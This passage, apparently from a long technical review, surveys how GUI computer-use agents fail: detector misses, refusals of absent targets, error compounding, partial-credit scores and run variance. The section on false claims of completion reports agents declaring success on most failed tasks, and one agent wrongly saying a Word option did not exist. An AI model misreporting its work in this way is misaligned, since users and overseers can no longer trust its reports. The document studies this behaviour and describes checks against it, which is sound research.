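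If the detector had missed the commands' targets at that rate, the agent would have had no number to choose for about 29 of the 100 commands, but only one command failed for this reason. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, though several explanations are plausible.

A mislabeled widget can count as a miss but still get a number. The detector tends to confuse input boxes with text buttons and combined buttons, which look similar. All three types get numbers, so the model can still click on a mislabeled input box. The box goes unnumbered only if the detector mistakes it for something non-interactive, such as a passage of text.

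A badly placed box can also be good enough for a tap. The button in the earlier example is 840 pixels wide and 130 high. If the detector's box is the right size but 60 pixels too low, the IoU is 70/190, or 0.37, which counts as a miss. But a tap at the centre of the box would still land on the button.

The commands may also have referred more often to widgets that are easy to detect. Someone recording how to follow an account, for example, probably taps large, clearly marked buttons more often than obscure icons. An average over widget types doesn't reflect this, because it weights every type equally, however rarely commands refer to it.

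Another GUIPilot experiment suggests that the recall figures are too low. When Liu and colleagues added widgets to screens, GUIPilot reported 98.6% of them. That would be unlikely if its detector missed three in ten, unless the added widgets were unusually easy to detect. A more useful measure for an agent would be the share of commands for which at least one numbered box has its centre inside the target.

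Other detectors are far from complete too. *GUI-360°* (2025) tested OmniParser and its second version on screenshots of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Both had an F1 score just above 0.40. This score combines precision *P*, the share of reported widgets that are real, with recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A score of 0.40 means that recall is at least 25%, but recall could be much higher if many of the reported widgets were false detections. General-purpose models, including GPT-5, did far worse at listing every widget, with scores from 0.019 to 0.128. A model that can find one named button may not be able to list them all.

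More complete labels in the training data may help. A detector trained on screens with only some of the widgets labelled may learn to treat the rest as background. *ScreenParse* (2026) presents a detector trained on complete labels. In sample screenshots, it missed far fewer widgets than OmniParser V2, but we can't tell from these samples how many more commands an agent would carry out.

*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2024) reports that replacing Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, with one fine-tuned to find interactive regions improved GPT-4V's accuracy on the original ScreenSpot test by 4.3%. The new detector may also have drawn tighter boxes or fewer false ones, so better recall may not explain the whole gain. A cleaner experiment would delete the target from a complete list of widgets and record the model's answer, but nobody seems to have published one.

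### What the model does without the right number

A model that can't find the target on its list may choose nothing, choose a similar widget or invent one. In one case found by Shao and colleagues, the web agent SeeAct needed to scroll sideways to reach a table column named "topics". Instead, it repeatedly found no match among the candidates and stopped.

AppAgent invented a widget when it tapped the nonexistent element 70, which crashed the program. Models that output coordinates can also invent widgets. In an example from *HalluClear* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated a "back arrow" on a screen where the right action was the phone's own back command.

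A model may also rely on where a widget usually is. *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes grounding models that give coordinates for absent targets because of such habits, such as assuming that a close button is near the top right corner. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar habit with icons. A model that has often seen three dots stand for "settings" may keep choosing them even when the app has a gear icon.

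The surrounding software can also discard a widget that the agent has found. The web agent LaVague rejected a valid target because something covered its centre, although other parts were clickable. Trying a second point inside the target would have avoided this failure.

It is unknown which response is most common when models choose from numbered lists. In their wider study of agent failures, Shao and colleagues counted invented targets together with false reports of success, so there is no separate figure for invented targets. For models that write coordinates, two benchmarks measure how often they refuse to click when the target is absent.

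### Clicking on widgets that are not there

In OSWorld-G, 54 instructions have no target on the screen, such as one to open the Firefox browser when there is no Firefox icon (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*). Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) made 900 such instructions for *VenusBench-GD* by changing the text, type, position or appearance in a valid instruction until nothing on the screen matched it. They prompt the model to return [−1, −1] if the task is infeasible.

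*AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists results for OSWorld-G that overlap with those of Zhou and colleagues. The table shows how often each model correctly refused.

| Model | OSWorld-G | VenusBench-GD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 40.7% |
| Jedi-7B | 7.4% | 11.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 0% | 0% |

The two Qwen models never refused in one test but usually did in the other. The most likely reason is that the second test explicitly allowed them to refuse, although the tests' instructions also differ. UI-TARS-72B, which specializes in interfaces, didn't refuse even with permission, and neither did most of the other specialized models that Zhou and colleagues tested. A high refusal rate alone isn't enough, since a model that refused every command would score 100%.

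Training on refusals doesn't guarantee that a model learns to refuse. Xie, Deng and colleagues trained Jedi on more than 2.6 million examples that paired an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, yet it rarely refused. Perhaps those examples were too easy. It is harder to tell that Firefox is missing from a screen that shows something fairly similar, such as Thunderbird, than to tell that a spreadsheet has no "add to cart" button.

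Training without examples of refusal may make a model even less likely to refuse when the target is missing. In T2T, fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on examples from video tutorials raised its accuracy on the 510 OSWorld-G instructions with a target from 62.4% to 68.0%, but its correct refusals fell from three to none. The drop in refusals is small enough to be chance, but the overall score would have hidden it either way.

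The same problem makes newer results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% on OSWorld-G, but a model that never refused could score up to 90.4%, so the score doesn't show how often Astra refuses.

These tests are only indirect evidence about detector misses, because their target is not on the screen at all, whereas a widget that the detector missed is still visible in the screenshot. A model might recognize the widget as unnumbered, or it might choose the number next to it.

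### Widgets missing from a tree

Accessibility trees have similar gaps because they contain only what an application exposes. They can lack custom-drawn content and, as *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) notes, list items that the application hasn't yet rendered. For example, a contact far down a long address book might not be in the tree until someone scrolls to it.

Even the operating system's own programs can leave controls out of the accessibility tree. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that macOS System Settings draws some controls in private layers without an accessibility tree. On Windows, a submenu's controls typically enter the tree only after the user opens the menu, according to *Enabling Uniform Computer Interaction Experience for Blind Users through Large Language Models* (2024).

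The agent's software can create further gaps when it trims the tree. An application may expose thousands of elements, many of them decorative or redundant. *Tactile* (2026) warns that trimming can remove a low-ranked element that the agent needs later. ScaleCUA's software drops elements whose text, description and value are all empty, which would include an icon button that the developer forgot to name.

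The DOM has the same weakness when a web page adds content only as the user scrolls. The ceiling formula applies in each case, with *m* as the share of targets missing from the model's list.

### How a miss affects software testing

An agent that looks for bugs can miss one if its detector misses a widget. In one test of GUIPilot, Liu and colleagues added a widget that should not have been on the screen. The detector missed it, so GUIPilot did not report it.

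A missed widget can also look like a bug in the app. If the detector finds a button in the designer's drawing but not in the finished app, GUIPilot reports the button as missing. And if the model can't press a button because the detector missed it, the app stays on the same screen and the transition appears broken.

The test in which GUIPilot caught all 100 faulty transitions would not have exposed this kind of false alarm. Every transition contained a deliberate error, so when GUIPilot stopped at one, that counted as a correct detection even if it stopped because of a missing number. Testers would need to include transitions that work properly and count how many of them GUIPilot reports.

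An agent that attributes every failed click to its own error may work around a real bug, while one that attributes every failed click to the app will report its own errors as bugs. *GUITester* (2026) tries to avoid both mistakes by detecting anomalies separately from deciding what caused them.

In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), an agent that reaches a defect must trigger it, recognize the symptom and report it. Claude Code triggered 87.8% of the defects it reached and recognized 87.3% of the ones it triggered. A simpler agent program using the same model triggered 81.2% and recognized 61.5% of those. Together, these rates mean that Claude Code recognized about 77% of the defects it reached and the simpler program about 50%. The benchmark doesn't attribute these losses to detectors, but a missed widget could contribute to them. The agent might fail to trigger a defect because it can't press the faulty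 button, or fail to recognize one because it never learns that a misplaced button exists.

### Coordinates and combined lists

The most direct remedy is to let the model click by coordinates when no number fits. If it succeeds on a share *f* of the missed widgets, the ceiling rises to

1 − *m*(1 − *f*)

With *m* at 5% and *f* at 90%, the ceiling rises from 95% to 99.5%. *f* will probably be lower than the model's usual accuracy, because the widgets a detector misses are often small or faint. The model also has to recognize when none of the numbers is right.

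Clicking by coordinates instead would have done little for GPT-4o, which hit only 6.6% of the basic targets in VenusBench-GD that way. Current models are much better at it. GPT-5.5 did almost as well in GUI-Lens without the list of detected items as with it, so a single missing entry should rarely matter to such a model. According to *Hybrid Computer Use*, this is why CUA Driver, a tool for desktop agents, supplies both the accessibility tree and a screenshot by default.

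Another approach is to merge the controls listed in the accessibility tree with those detected in the screenshot. *UFO2* (2025) describes a Windows agent that first collects the visible, enabled controls from the tree. The agent then runs OmniParser V2 on the screenshot, adds controls that the tree lacks and removes duplicates. ScaleCUA does much the same for the macOS settings.

If a tree omits 5% of the targets and a detector misses 10%, merging their results would leave only 0.5% missing, provided the gaps were independent. Independence is plausible for a large custom-drawn button, which the tree omits but a detector can easily find. But both could miss a faint, unlabelled icon. Merging also adds the detector's false boxes, which give the model more wrong numbers to choose from.

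### Looking again after a scroll or zoom

Changing the view gives the detector a chance to find a widget it missed, which a plain retry does not. Scrolling can bring a hidden widget onto the screen, and enlarging the image can make a small one easier to detect. For Windows menus, a program can find hidden controls in advance. *Enabling Uniform Computer Interaction Experience for Blind Users through Large Language Models* describes a crawler that operates an application's controls and records which further controls each action reveals.

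The best evidence for zooming comes from models that write coordinates rather than from detectors. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging the screenshot for Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Zooming by a fixed amount found 63.5% of the targets, and adapting the zoom to the target's apparent size found 59.6%. At least one of the two methods found the target in 68.9% of cases. They therefore missed partly different targets, which suggests that running a detector on several views would also recover some misses.

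But zooming can remove the target from view. Kwak and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro narrow the search on ScreenSpot-Pro step by step. The final crop contained the target in 93.2% of cases when it was 1,800 pixels wide, but in only 72.6% when it was 400 pixels wide. Letting the search zoom out after an apparent error raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points. An agent that detects widgets in a close-up should therefore also keep the list of widgets detected on the full screen.

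### Allowing the answer "not present"

Checking feasibility separately can greatly improve refusals. Kwak and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about whether an instruction was feasible before any attempt to locate the target. It rejected 68.5% of the OSWorld-G instructions without a target, compared with 38.9% when the same model had to decide and point in one answer. It also wrongly rejected 3.3% of the valid instructions. Another configuration rejected 78.0% of the instructions without a target, but also 5.3% of the valid ones.

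Wang and colleagues chose a more cautious rule. Their software prompts the model to answer yes or no on whether anything on the screen can carry out the instruction, and on whether a red circle around the proposed click is on the target. It refuses only if the average probability of "yes" is below 3%. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this rule caught 15 of the 54 cases where the target was absent, and with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B it caught 8. The false refusal rates were 0.8% and 0.4%, and nearly all of those refusals replaced clicks that would have missed anyway.

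The better choice depends on how often targets are absent. In OSWorld-G, almost one instruction in ten has no target. Out of 1,000 instructions with that mix, the check by Kwak and colleagues would correctly reject about 66 and wrongly reject about 30. If only 1% of the targets were absent, it would correctly reject 7 and wrongly reject 33, so an agent that gave up after every rejection would mostly abandon commands whose targets were present.

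Refusing to click is more useful if the agent then looks at the screen again. The grounding prompt in *EchoPath* (2026), an agent that replays remembered procedures, tells the model to return no coordinates if the target is missing or ambiguous. If a dialog hides a remembered target, the prompt allows the model to propose one safe click to close the dialog, but not to continue with the rest of the task.

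An agent that picks widgets from a numbered list could also check the screenshot separately. If the widget is visible but has no number, the detector has missed it, and the model can try giving coordinates to click instead. If the widget isn't visible, the agent can scroll, close a dialog or ask the user.

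## Why do whole tasks fail when most single steps succeed?

An agent that rarely fails at a single command can still fail at most long tasks, because they require many commands to succeed in a row. In GUIPilot's test, GPT-4o carried out 90% of single transitions on the first trial, but scenarios averaged about seven transitions. If each transition had an independent 90% chance of success and GPT-4o could not repair a failure, it would complete only 48% of the scenarios.

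### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then

*p*ⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.4% | 94% | 83% | 55% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

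Small differences in agents' success rates on single steps become very large differences on long tasks. On a 318-step task, an agent with a 99% success rate per step would almost always fail, while one with 99.9% would usually succeed. To complete nine in ten tasks of that length, an agent could fail at only about one step in 3,000.

### Does the formula predict real results?

Two desktop benchmarks with tasks of very different lengths allow a rough test of how errors compound over a task. OSWorld-Verified, which replaced XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* in July 2025, has tasks of about 30 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of them, which would mean a success rate of 99.4% per step if every step had to succeed. *OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of 318 actions per task, so at that rate about 15% of its tasks would succeed. The best result in June 2026 was 20.6%.

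This looks like a fairly good prediction, but the figures come from different agents. Claude Opus 4.7 took the 318 actions, issuing them one at a time, and completed 13.9% of the tasks. The 20.6% belongs to Opus 4.8, which could issue several actions at once and averaged 482 per task. Opus 4.8 also ran with single actions, so the same model has two results on the same tasks:

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Actions per task | Predicted completion | Actual completion |
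|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 191 | 32% | 18.5% |
| Batches of actions | 482 | 6% | 20.6% |

The two predictions differ by a factor of more than five, while the actual results are almost the same. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Taking extra screenshots or waiting for a page to load adds steps without adding much risk.

Measuring task length by human working time gives yet another estimate. A skilled person needs about two minutes for a typical OSWorld task and 1.6 hours for a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, which is 48 times as long. If Opus 4.8 had the same chance of failing for each minute of human working time, it would complete about one OSWorld 2.0 task in 6,000.

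Using the average task length also makes the predicted completion rate too low when tasks vary in length. If half of the tasks took 118 steps and the other half 518, the average would still be 318, but an agent that succeeds at 99.4% of steps would complete 27% of the tasks, compared with 15% if they all took 318 steps, because its completion rate would rise more on the shorter tasks than it would fall on the longer ones.

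The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. But an agent that misunderstands the goal will probably make many related errors, and one that doesn't know a program will struggle with every step in it. Some of the failures on OSWorld-Verified may come from tasks that Opus 4.8 would fail however few steps they took, in which case 99.4% is not the actual success rate of any particular step.

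Longer tasks fail more often, as expected if errors compound over steps. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. But longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, such as needing information from more programs.

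Short tasks can be hard as well. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, with an average score below 30%, and only 11% were easy. These percentages are consistent with a group of only nine or 18 tasks, so they are rough. In one task, a pop-up on a travel site keeps moving. A person closes it easily, but the agent clicks where it was in the last screenshot.

### Full completion and partial credit

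More recent scores on *OSWorld 2.0* are much higher than 20.6%, but many are partial scores, which include credit for unfinished tasks. The following results come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

| Model, at its highest effort | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
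| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |

OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to that model's partial score here and far above its full completion rate. The headline results of 60% to 73% on this benchmark are therefore almost certainly partial scores, and don't mean that agents now finish two-thirds of such tasks.

Opus 5 has two leaderboard entries at the same setting, with no explanation. The higher entry's exact score, 44.33%, doesn't match any whole number of the 108 tasks. It fits 43 out of 97, so that entry may leave some tasks out. If those tasks counted as failures, the rate would be about 40%. Steel.dev warns that published results also mix different benchmark releases, step limits and graders. Full completion has clearly risen since June, but the size of the increase is less certain.

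A high score is not necessarily evidence of skill with buttons and menus, because agents can also work by other means. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that runs shell commands on OSWorld 2.0 as well as clicking and typing. Even without such an addition, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces.

The two measures together show how close agents come on the tasks they don't finish. In its higher entry, Opus 5 earned an average of 60% of the credit on unfinished tasks, and Opus 4.8 earned 43%. Partly finished work may be of little use to the person who assigned it. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim using receipts, bank records and a previous report. Agents found much of the evidence and submitted the claim, but with wrong amounts or missing attachments, so an accounts department would probably send it back.

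Allowing more steps tends to raise partial credit more than full completion. When the step limit rose from 300 to 500, Opus 4.7's partial score went from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its full completion rate only went from 13.0% to 13.9%. Running out of steps is therefore not the main reason it fails.

### What happens after an error

The simple formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent can often click again or go back. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of completing the task becomes

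(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ

ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. An agent that fails at one step in ten but repairs nine in ten of its errors completes a ten-step task 90% of the time. It does as well as an agent that fails at one step in a hundred and never repairs anything.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how much a bad step matters. The researchers divided 305 desktop tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, with every subgoal depending on the ones before it. Human annotators labeled every step in a set of recorded runs, and the researchers used these labels to test models as judges. The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human reviewer. The researchers then used it to assess 14 models.

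Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall result. It made progress on 89.6% of its steps and completed 77.7% of the tasks, taking an average of 67 steps per task. If every step without progress had been fatal, it would have completed fewer than one task in 1,000. Its actual completion rate corresponds to one fatal error in about 270 steps. Most steps without progress are therefore harmless, and some are checks or pauses.

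Failures also cluster within tasks. Opus 4.8 completed 86.7% of the feasible subgoals and missed about five in each task it failed. An agent that gets stuck on the third of nine subgoals can't reach the remaining six, so one obstacle accounts for many missed subgoals. If each subgoal had succeeded or failed independently, Opus 4.8 would have completed only 27% of the tasks.

GPT-5.6-Luna completed 93.2% of the subgoals, more than Opus 4.8, but only 74.4% of the tasks. It missed only about two subgoals in each failed task, so its failures were smaller than Opus 4.8's but slightly more common. The judge is from the same model family as Luna and may score it more leniently, although it ranked four Claude models above itself on whole tasks.

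Opus 4.8 does far better on OSWorld-Pro than on OSWorld 2.0, and task length explains only part of the gap. At its OSWorld-Pro rate of fatal errors, it would complete 49% of 191-step tasks, but on OSWorld 2.0 it completed 18.5% with that many single actions. Scoring also contributes, because OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as complete if the agent achieved it at any point, even if a later action undid it, while OSWorld 2.0 scores the final state.

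The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 also require the agent to remember and update more information. In one, the agent processes purchase orders while new chat messages change the budget and the permitted suppliers. An agent can make each click correctly and still follow a rule that no longer applies. The screen shows no sign of such errors, and agents rarely look for them. None of the five models in the analysis spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from or repairing errors.

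### Which errors are the most common?

Studies differ on the most common cause of agent failures, largely because they count different things. Shao and colleagues looked for defects in the software that connects a model to the screen. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied commands that eight blind people gave to an agent on their own computers over three weeks. Wang and colleagues examined individual steps.

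| Study | What it counted | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 335 software failures in 40 applications | Invalid next step 55.5%, wrong view of the screen 26.3%, outdated feedback 18.2% |
| Kodandaram and colleagues | 597 unsuccessful runs by GPT-5 | Grounding 24.6%, undiscovered menu path 21.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Steps by Claude Opus 4.8, in successful and failed runs | No progress on 25.7% of drags and pointer movements, but only 7.5% of clicks |

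The 55.5% in the first row is a share of failures counted by application, so it doesn't mean that over half of failed runs involve an invalid step. Shao and colleagues confirmed 99 defects, mostly starting from users' bug reports, and then looked for the same mistakes in the other applications. They added to the count for each application where they reproduced a failure, so a mistake that many programmers make counts many times, even if it rarely makes a run fail. The most widespread mistake, found in 65% of the applications, was not checking whether the agent was making progress before accepting its next step.

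This count excludes errors that come from the model alone, such as a bad plan that the software carries out correctly. But it shows how easily failures go unnoticed, since 119 of the 335 produced wrong behavior without stopping the program.

The blind users' 1,258 commands come closer to everyday use. They involved 12 Windows applications, mainly Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. GPT-5 carried out 52.5% of the commands. It was good at simple changes with a visible control, such as setting narrow margins, but often failed to find how to set custom margins, which requires a further dialog. When a user asked for a table of 15 by 15 cells, agents stopped at the largest size in the visible grid instead of opening the menu for larger tables.

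Many of these runs failed late. In 431 of the 597, GPT-5 completed at least one necessary step, and in those runs it completed 68.3% of the necessary steps on average. In about a fifth of these partly completed runs, it left out one of the user's requirements. For example, an agent changed the font to Arial but did not set the size to 14. The success rate might have been lower on a random sample of the users' work, because some users avoided sensitive tasks and stopped trying the kinds of tasks that had failed.

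Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define errors. In one case, a model asked to password-protect a Word document looked for the control under the Home tab, but it was under Review. Kodandaram and colleagues count this as a grounding error, a category that includes controls the model has invented or misplaced. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only when the model intends the right target but the click misses. Under that definition, the password example would probably be a failure to find a hidden operation. A detector miss could also fall into several of these categories.

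The tasks matter just as much. Choi and colleagues applied the same four labels to GPT-5.4-mini on different benchmarks. The rate of grounding errors was 27.5% on OSWorld and 70.0% on WebForge, a set of web tasks. The rate for hidden operations was 67.1% on OSWorld and 8.0% on WebForge. Desktop programs keep many commands in menus, while web pages tend to show their controls directly but make them small and crowded.

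A single failed run can also have several labels. On OSWorld, Choi and colleagues found misunderstandings of the task or plan in 82.6% of failures and misreadings of the screen in 73.1%, so most failures had more than one apparent cause. A developer can't tell from these percentages how many runs would succeed if one cause were removed, because an agent that learns to click accurately may still fail at the next menu.

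The types of action that fail most often can also differ between models. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the share of drags and pointer movements that made progress rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. For MiniMax M3, a much weaker model, even ordinary clicks made progress only 39.0% of the time. These figures are less certain than the completion rates, because the judge was considerably worse than people at recognizing progress. Still, one model's common failures are probably a poor guide to another's.

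### False claims of completion

Most failed runs on OSWorld end with the agent reporting success. In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) present VLAA-GUI, an agent system designed to prevent this. They tested it on 361 tasks with a limit of 100 steps, both with and without a completion check.

| Model | Completion check | False claims | Share of failed tasks |
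|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 105 | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 91 | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 102 | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 100 | 86.2% |

The often-cited figure of 86% is therefore the lowest of the four, and it is a share of the failed tasks only. With the check, Sonnet falsely claimed success on 25.2% of all tasks. If it also claimed success on nearly all the tasks it completed, about one in four of its claims was false.

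Some of these claims may have been true, since checkers wrongly reject some correct results. Audits of other runs found such errors in one recorded failure in ten. At that rate, most of the failed tasks here would still have ended with a false claim.

At the start of a run, the agent turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen at the end. When it judges that all of them are met, a separate call to the same model compares the instruction with the screen and recent actions. The run ends only if this second judgment also finds visible evidence for every condition.

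In one case, the agent was told to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed one master slide, which sets the format for other slides, and declared the task finished. The judge rejected this because the number was still gray. The agent then found and changed a second master slide, but the judge rejected its claim again because the file was unsaved. The agent saved the file, and the judge accepted its third claim.

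The check removed 14 of Sonnet's false claims but only two of Gemini's. Gemini's share fell mainly because the number of failed tasks rose, from about 111 to 116 according to the published percentages. The judge depends on what the screen shows, so it can be wrong when a document looks right but the file on disk still has the old contents.

When an agent claims success too early, an error it might have repaired becomes a failed task. If Sonnet had noticed the gray number on its own, for example, it would have had plenty of steps left to fix it. Repetitive loops are a much smaller problem in these tests. They occurred in 12.1% of Sonnet's failed tasks and 20.7% of Gemini's when the agents had no mechanism to break them.

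Agents can also give up too soon. When a blind user asked for custom margins in Word, the agent wrongly reported that the option didn't exist. This may be as misleading as a false claim of success, especially if checking the menus with a screen reader is slow.

### Detours and loops on the way to success

An agent can make mistakes along the way and still complete a task. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on real Android phones with a benchmark called GraceBench. Eleven models each attempted 169 tasks in ten apps, once with a short statement of the goal and once with step-by-step instructions. There were 3,718 runs in total, each limited to 15 actions.

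The researchers mapped the screens of each app, 2,909 in total, and the actions that lead from one screen to another. They marked the part of the map that contains sensible routes for each task. A model then watched a video of every step and decided whether the agent was on a route, had left it, had returned to it, or had achieved nothing. They compared a 10% sample of these labels with human judgments.

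Three of their measures describe how stable a run is:

- The deviation rate is the share of an agent's actions that leave the sensible routes.
- The loop burden is the share of steps spent in loops, counting only runs that contain one.
- Recovery ability depends on whether and how fast an agent returns after leaving a route. A return after one step scores 1, a return after two steps scores 1/2, a return after four scores 1/4, and no return scores 0. The result is the average over all deviations.

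Of the 3,718 runs, 1,294 succeeded, and 663 of those (51.24%) contained a deviation or a loop. In 126 successful runs, the agent stayed on a sensible route but looped along it. Some of the deviations may have been harmless, since a map can't include every reasonable way to use an app. But a detour through the wrong screen can have side effects.

Failed runs were much less stable than successful ones. With step-by-step instructions, 31% of the actions in failed runs were deviations, compared with 9% in successful runs. Loops occurred in 65% of failed runs and 21% of successful ones. These differences don't prove that deviations and loops caused the failures. A run that is going badly also tends to last longer, which leaves more time for loops.

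The loop figures are far higher than those of Han and colleagues, who found loops in at most about a fifth of failed desktop tasks. The studies define loops differently, and several of the models in GraceBench are weak. Han and colleagues also gave their agents a tool for writing code, so the agents had an alternative when clicking didn't work.

Step-by-step instructions didn't help agents finish more tasks. Averaged over the eleven models, the success rate was 34.4% with them and 35.2% with only the goal. Agents with detailed instructions left the sensible routes less often, so working out the route doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in these apps. Detailed instructions may also mislead agents when the app shows something unexpected, because they describe only one route.

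GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9% with both kinds of instruction, but the lowest recovery ability, at about 0.45. It returned to a sensible route after 56% to 58% of its deviations. Qwen3.8-Flash returned after 86% of its deviations when it had only the goal, and its recovery ability was 0.72, but it completed 37.9% of the tasks.

This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at correcting a given mistake. It deviated less often than Qwen3.8-Flash, so it may have avoided the easy mistakes that other models made and quickly corrected, leaving only the difficult ones. To compare recovery fairly, testers would have to start every model on the same wrong screen with the same number of actions left.

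## Why does the same command work once and fail the next time?

An agent may carry out a command once and fail at it the next day for three reasons. The model may choose a different action given the same input. The screen may have changed, for example because of a new theme or a pop-up. Or the command may be ambiguous, and the agent may interpret it differently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied all three causes on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, running every task three times per condition.

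### Random choices in the model

A language model gives every possible next symbol a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a symbol at random. If symbol *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*)/Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures favor the symbol with the highest score, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes that symbol.

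Suppose a model has to answer with a widget number, and at a temperature of 1 it gives widget 3 a probability of 60% and widget 7 a probability of 40%. At 0.7, the default in these experiments, the probability of widget 3 rises to 64%, and at zero it becomes 100%. A temperature of zero therefore removes all the failures if widget 3 is right, but if widget 7 is right, the agent fails every time, and trying again on the same screen can't help.

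Customers can't always choose the temperature, and GPT-5 requires a temperature of 1. Even at a temperature of zero, identical requests can produce different answers, because a server processes many requests together and the size of the batch slightly affects how it rounds numbers. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore tested three open models at a temperature of zero with software that removes this batch effect.

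| Model | One trial, random | One trial, deterministic | pass^3, random | pass^3, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 0.226 | 0.259 | 0.125 | 0.180 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.253 | 0.290 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.329 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.166 |

Without randomness, OpenCUA reliably solved a net 20 more tasks and UI-TARS 19 more, but Qwen reliably solved 20 fewer. All three changes were significant. Qwen may have declined because a model that always takes the highest-scoring action has more trouble getting out of a loop.

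Pass^3 was much lower than the one-trial rate for all three models, though the two would have been equal if the agent and the computer had behaved identically in every run. After one success, deterministic Qwen had a 57% chance of succeeding in both of the other runs, compared with 69% for OpenCUA and 71% for UI-TARS. Much of the remaining variation probably came from outside the model. For example, if a page loads half a second later, the screenshot differs, and even a deterministic model may choose a different action.

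### Fixed plans and plans from earlier runs

An agent can also change its approach between runs, for instance by using a menu in one and a keyboard shortcut in the next. To prevent this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had each model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then follow that plan in every run at a temperature of zero. Qwen's pass^3 recovered to 0.219, almost its original value. OpenCUA's rose slightly further, to 0.188, but UI-TARS's fell from 0.205 to 0.169. Such a plan can easily be wrong because the model writes it before opening any menus.

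Plans based on earlier runs used more information. A model compared the successful and failed runs of a task, listed what to do and what to avoid, and wrote a plan for the next three runs. It then refined the plan using those runs. All the runs used clarified instructions (described below). The table gives pass^3 at each stage.

| Model | No plan | First plan | Refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.618 | 0.651 |
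| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.673 | 0.632 | 0.662 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.382 | 0.435 | 0.424 |

GPT-5 clearly improved. Claude got significantly worse with the first plan, and the refined plan only brought it back to about where it had started. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude often solves tasks by writing code. The effects of code may not show on the screen, so the model that compares the runs can miss them and give incomplete advice.

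The conditions favored planning because the model knew from the checker which runs had succeeded, and it wrote each plan for a task that the agent then repeated. Someone who has an agent do the same job every month could use this method if they note which runs worked. The results provide little evidence about whether such plans would help with new tasks.

### Small changes to the desktop

To test the effect of appearance, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues kept one run of each task on the standard Ubuntu desktop and moved the other two to altered desktops. They changed the cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone on both altered desktops, and the wallpaper on one. None of these changes should have affected whether an agent could complete a task.

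When the standard desktop was changed, Claude's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, a net loss of 20 reliably solved tasks. Its average success rate fell less, from 0.702 to 0.675. GPT-5's pass^3 fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which was not significant. Kimi was already so unreliable on the standard desktop that the changes barely affected its pass^3 of 0.357.

The experiment changed everything at once, so we can't tell which change caused the trouble. Moving the dock could plausibly be the cause, since it moves icons that an agent may need. The time zone is arguably more than cosmetic, because "tomorrow" can be a different date in Tokyo than in Los Angeles.

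### Different versions of an app

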